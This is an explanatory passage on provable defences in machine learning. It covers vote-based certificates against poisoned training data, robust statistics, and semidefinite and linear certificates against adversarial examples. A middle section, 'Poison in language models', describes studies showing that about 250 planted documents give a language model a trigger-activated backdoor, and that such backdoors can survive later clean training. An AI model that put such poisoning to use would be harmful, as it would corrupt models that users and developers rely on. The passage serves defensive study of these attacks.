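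In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) also covered inserted and deleted examples. They split the training data into separate parts, trained a classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote "cat" and 30 vote "dog", any 19 insertions leave "cat" ahead by at least 51 to 49.

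The strength of this guarantee varied greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi could certify the prediction for at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, the full set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Voting requires splitting the training data into many small parts, and photographs are harder to learn from a small part.

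*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, then no defence with *N* training examples can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, voting would be optimal up to a constant factor, provided that each voter learns as efficiently as possible.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026) gives exact certificates for standard training procedures without changing how the defender trains. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026) extends voting to text by calculating how many training examples an attacker would have to poison to force a particular harmful word or phrase. In tests, splitting and voting cut the success rate of practical attacks from 40–48% to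 below 6%.

### Poison in language models

Unlike a spam filter, a large language model learns from a large part of the public web, and an attacker is more likely to want to plant a backdoor than to worsen its overall performance. A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains some trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be roughly 155,000 documents for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

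*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the real number can be far smaller. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

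This is probably because the trigger appears only in the poisoned text, so adding clean text gives the model no evidence against the planted behaviour.

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed between the smallest model and the largest. This is awkward for a threat model that states the attacker's power as a share of the training data, because the share that ordinary training can withstand falls as the dataset grows. The attacker's effort also depends on how many documents they have to write and place.

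The 2017 certificate also doesn't rule out backdoors, because it limits average loss on clean data, which do not contain the trigger. Even if it applied to language models, its bound could be correct while a backdoor worked every time. With 0.00016% of the training data poisoned, even a loss of 100 on the worst point would raise the bound by only 0.00016.

Certificates that count examples suit this threat better, but they would require training many models. Each inserted document can switch one model's vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so a guarantee against 250 documents needs a lead of more than 500 votes. The developer would have to train over 500 separate models, each on less than a five-hundredth of the text, and would lose most of the benefit of a large dataset.

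Anthropic describes the backdoors in this study as simple, with low-stakes effects, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that the effect of poison in pretraining data can survive a full course of clean later training, though it weakened sharply as they cut the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size.

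The poisoned share of the training data still matters when the harm is a general loss of quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned language models and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poisoned share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. Steinhardt's early bounds address this kind of harm, and a threat model based on ε is still a sensible way to describe it.

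### Robust statistics at Berkeley

At Berkeley, Steinhardt continued the work on resilience with Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao. Their paper *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, first released in 2019, extends the idea from means to other estimates, such as regression, and from added outliers to other kinds of corruption. For example, a faulty scale may add 100 grams to every weight in a dataset. A limit on the share of bad points is no use here because every point is wrong, though only slightly.

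Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt measured such corruption by the average distance the data must move to turn the clean distribution into the corrupted one. They showed that a learner can still recover a good estimate if the quantity it is estimating is stable under a certain family of mild changes to the data. Resilience of the mean under deletions is one case of this stability. The broader threat model covers faults that the 2017 papers could not, but its budget is still an average over the whole dataset, so a backdoor made of 250 documents among the equivalent of 150 million would use up almost none of it.

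## Can a neural network be proved safe against adversarial examples?

An attacker who cannot touch the training data can still tamper with the finished model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For images, researchers usually assume the attacker can change each pixel by at most δ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. With δ = 0.1, a handwritten digit stays easy to read, but changes this small can cut an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero.

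Between 2014 and 2018, researchers proposed many defences and other researchers kept breaking them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. The gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as each pixel changes, and attackers usually follow it to find an adversarial example. A defence can make the gradient useless to attackers without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found ways around this and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

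They also pointed out that a defender has to rule out every attack, because one that works is enough. Only a proof can do that. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs, one of them Steinhardt's.

### Training a network together with its certificate

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang studied networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of the pixels and applies a simple function to it, most commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network combines the units' outputs into a score for each class. Let *f* be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so an attack succeeds if it pushes *f* above zero.

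If *f* were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the best attack would move every pixel by δ in the harmful direction. That would raise *f* by δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In a network the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it varies from image to image, so the bound uses its largest size:

*f* after the attack ≤ *f* before + δ × largest gradient size on any image within the attacker's reach

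The size of a gradient here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose the right digit leads every other by at least 3 points and the gradient size never exceeds 20. With δ = 0.1, an attack can then shift the lead by at most 2, so the image gets a certificate. If the limit on the gradient size were 40, the shift could be as large as 4, and the image would get no certificate, though it might still be safe. Some earlier defences made the gradient small only at the training images. The gradient still changed sharply nearby, which stronger attacks could exploit.

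Finding the largest gradient is hard. In a network with one hidden layer, the image affects the gradient only through the slope of each unit, which for a ReLU is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Raghunathan and colleagues let the slopes take any values between 0 and 1, including combinations that no real image produces. The size of the gradient is then the maximum of

Σ *t*ⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

over all slopes *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and all *t*ⱼ between −1 and 1. *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel *j* to unit *i*, *v*ᵢ is that unit's weight in *f*, and the *t*ⱼ pick out absolute values. Because the unknowns multiply each other, this is a quadratic problem. It resembles MAXCUT, a problem in graph theory that is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method.

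The researchers therefore used a relaxation, an easier optimisation problem whose maximum is an upper bound on the original's. They put the product of every pair of unknowns into a matrix, so the quantity to maximise became a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. A *semidefinite program* maximises such a sum under linear constraints on the entries and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the pairwise dot products of some set of vectors. The relaxation allows vectors with more than one component as well as the single numbers of the original problem, so its maximum is either the same or higher.

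For example, if three numbers lie between −1 and 1, the lowest possible sum of their three pairwise products is −1, because at least two of the numbers share a sign. The relaxed problem replaces the numbers with vectors of length 1. Three vectors can point 120 degrees apart, which makes each product −0.5 and the sum −1.5. This answer is too pessimistic, but a computer can find it efficiently even for large problems.

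Solving one of these programs took about ten minutes, too long to repeat at every step of training. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided this by using the *dual*, a companion problem that minimises where the original maximises and has the same answer. Any trial solution of the dual gives an upper bound, so training can adjust the network's weights and the dual's variables together, and the dual's current value is a certificate at every step.

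Training on an upper bound also avoids a weakness of adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains the model on the strongest attacks its designers can compute. Those attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage, and training can reduce that bound just by making attacks harder to find. A loose upper bound overstates the possible damage, so training tends to move away from networks whose upper bounds are loose.

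### The first results

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, using a network with 500 hidden units. The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test digits, and the certificate proved that no attack with δ = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 15%, so the true worst case is between those two figures. For networks trained without the certificate, the bound was too high to be useful.

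Wong and Kolter (2017) reached a similar goal at almost the same time in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They used a linear program, which has only linear constraints and no matrix condition. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the graph of its true output is flat at 0 for negative inputs and then rises to 1. The linear program allows any output in the triangle between this bent line and the straight line joining its ends.

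A network that computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 1, because only one unit can be on at a time. Bounding each unit separately gives 1 + 1 = 2. The triangle limits the first unit to (1 + *x*)/2 and the second to (1 − *x*)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every *x*, so the linear relaxation is exact in this case.

For a network of the same design as Raghunathan's, Wong and Kolter's linear method proved that the error was at most 26%, compared with 35% for Raghunathan's semidefinite method. But an actual attack did more damage to Wong and Kolter's network, raising its error to 22%. Neither method gave a useful bound on the other's network. The semidefinite bound was 93% on Wong and Kolter's, and the linear bound was 99% on Raghunathan's. The larger difference was that the linear method could handle deeper networks. For a convolutional network, which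 applies the same small filters across the image, Wong and Kolter proved an error below 5.8%.

### Several layers, and networks trained by other methods

Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang described a different semidefinite program in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. Instead of bounding the gradient, they described each ReLU exactly. If *x* goes in and *z* comes out, then

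*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x*, and *z*(*z* − *x*) = 0

The equation means that *z* is either 0 or *x*, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. If *x* = −2, *z* is either 0 or −2, and *z* ≥ 0 rules out −2. If *x* = 3, *z* is either 0 or 3, and *z* ≥ 3 rules out 0. These conditions are at most quadratic, so the researchers could again replace products with matrix entries. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so a deeper network only needs the same three conditions for every layer.

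The gain comes from treating the units jointly. In an example from the paper, *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −δ and δ, and the network computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The true maximum is 2δ. The triangle relaxation gives 3δ because it limits each unit separately, while the joint relaxation gives (1 + √2)δ, or about 2.41δ. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for random weights and as many units as pixels, a network 100 times as wide has a gap roughly ten times as large.

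They computed certificates for three MNIST networks on 1,000 test images, again with δ = 0.1. None of the networks had been trained with the joint certificate.

| Error on MNIST | Network trained with the gradient certificate | Network trained with the linear certificate | Four-layer network trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an actual attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Joint certificate | at most 20% | at most 20% | at most 18% |
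| Linear certificate | at most 97% | at most 22% | at most 100% |
| Gradient certificate | at most 35% | at most 93% | does not apply |

The joint certificate gave the lowest bound on every network, including the two trained with rival certificates. Much of the 35% bound in the first paper therefore came from the proof being loose rather than the network being weak. The linear certificate is exact for any unit that stays on, or stays off, for every image the attacker could produce. On the network trained for that certificate, only 20% of units switched between on and off around a typical image, compared with 75% on the network trained with the gradient certificate.

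Zhang (2020) studied a simplified version of the attack problem in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. He proved that the joint certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too cautious for several hidden layers.

### Cost, size and the wrong threat

The joint certificate was slow to compute, taking about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, or 17 days for the 1,000 images, compared with five minutes per image for the linear one. The available software could not handle convolutional networks. Raghunathan and colleagues hoped for faster solvers, but exact search was already becoming competitive. They reported that Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake had used it to certify errors of at most 4.4% and 7.2% for convolutional networks on MNIST. On the network trained with the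 gradient certificate, however, exact search could only prove that the error was at most 30%, while the joint certificate proved it was at most 20%.

A deeper objection is that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes in every pixel. They can put a sticker on a road sign, wear patterned glasses to fool face recognition, or reword a sentence. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that many such changes had no good mathematical description. They replied that nobody had solved even the simple case, and that their method extends to any limit on the input that can be written as linear or quadratic constraints. This is a good reason to study small pixel changes first, but a certificate against them is still of little use against attacks such as stickers.

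### Certified robustness in 2026

Researchers now compare verification programs in an annual contest. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network. Where they are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. Semidefinite relaxation is not among the methods listed for any of the thirteen programs in the contest, which suggests that the linear approach has won in practice. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A bug in a verifier can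 produce a false proof, so the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

One of the 2026 benchmarks uses image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with the best current methods for certified robustness. For CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs, the figures for his standard network were:

| δ | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
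| 2/255 (about 0.008) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 (about 0.03) | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary networks classify about 95% of the same photographs correctly, so the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy, even when it covers only changes that people would barely notice. Computing time also still limits what can be proved. Kaulen allowed 1,000 seconds for each proof, and about 5% of 60,000 attempts across his six networks ran out of time.

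The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but some of the tests on it let the attacker change only one pixel. The two networks in a benchmark designed for transformers, the type of network behind language models, have at most 76,000 parameters. The largest model in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had about 170,000 times as many. The contest also includes a language benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers only a small classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input.

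Faster computers alone would not close this gap, because a certificate for a chatbot would also need a precise definition of a harmful answer and of the rewordings an attacker could use. Steinhardt raised the same difficulty about speech transcription in 2015.

### From proof to measurement

Even if nobody can state the threat model in advance, researchers can measure how well a defence copes with attacks its designers did not prepare for. Steinhardt worked on this while he was at OpenAI and Berkeley. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced the method, in which researchers attack a model with kinds of distortion absent from its training, at many strengths, and compare it with a model trained on them.

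Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested each model against six held-out attacks, four of them new, including simulated fog and snow arranged to mislead the model as much as possible. A score of 100 on an attack means that the model does as well as one trained against that attack.

An undefended model averaged 14.0. Training against small pixel changes of up to 4 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale raised the average to 42.3. Raising the limit to 32 steps increased the score against pixel changes from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average to 31.8, so a researcher who tested only against pixel changes would have thought the defence was improving.

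Training against a limit on the total change to the image worked better, with an average of 50.7. Training against both kinds took twice as much computing and reached only 50.9. These defences also made the models less accurate on clean images. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits instead of attacks, raised a standard network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on clean images.

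Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023 to nineteen attacks, eight of which form the main test. A standard network, ResNet-50, had an accuracy of 1.6% under attack, and the best model reached 27.7%. ConvNeXt-V2, a large modern network, scored 19.2% but got every image wrong under pixel changes of 4/255. A ResNet-50 trained against pixel changes classified 38.9% of images correctly under those changes, but only 10.0% under the unforeseen attacks. Robustness to small pixel changes, which is what most certificates guarantee, is therefore a poor guide to robustness in general.

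At Berkeley, Steinhardt and his student Dan Hendrycks also built tests of robustness to distributional shift, which involve no attacker. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that they and their colleagues chose because classifiers got them wrong. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) added ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. A network trained on heavily edited images got 8.0% of ordinary photographs wrong and 53.2% of the renditions. A network pretrained on ten times as much data still got 62.8% of the renditions wrong, but it did better on ImageNet-A, with 11.4% accuracy against 3.9% for the network trained on edited images. A method that helps with one kind of shift may do little for another, so a single test cannot measure overall robustness.

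In 2023 Steinhardt and two Berkeley colleagues studied why safety training often fails to stop language models from complying with harmful requests.
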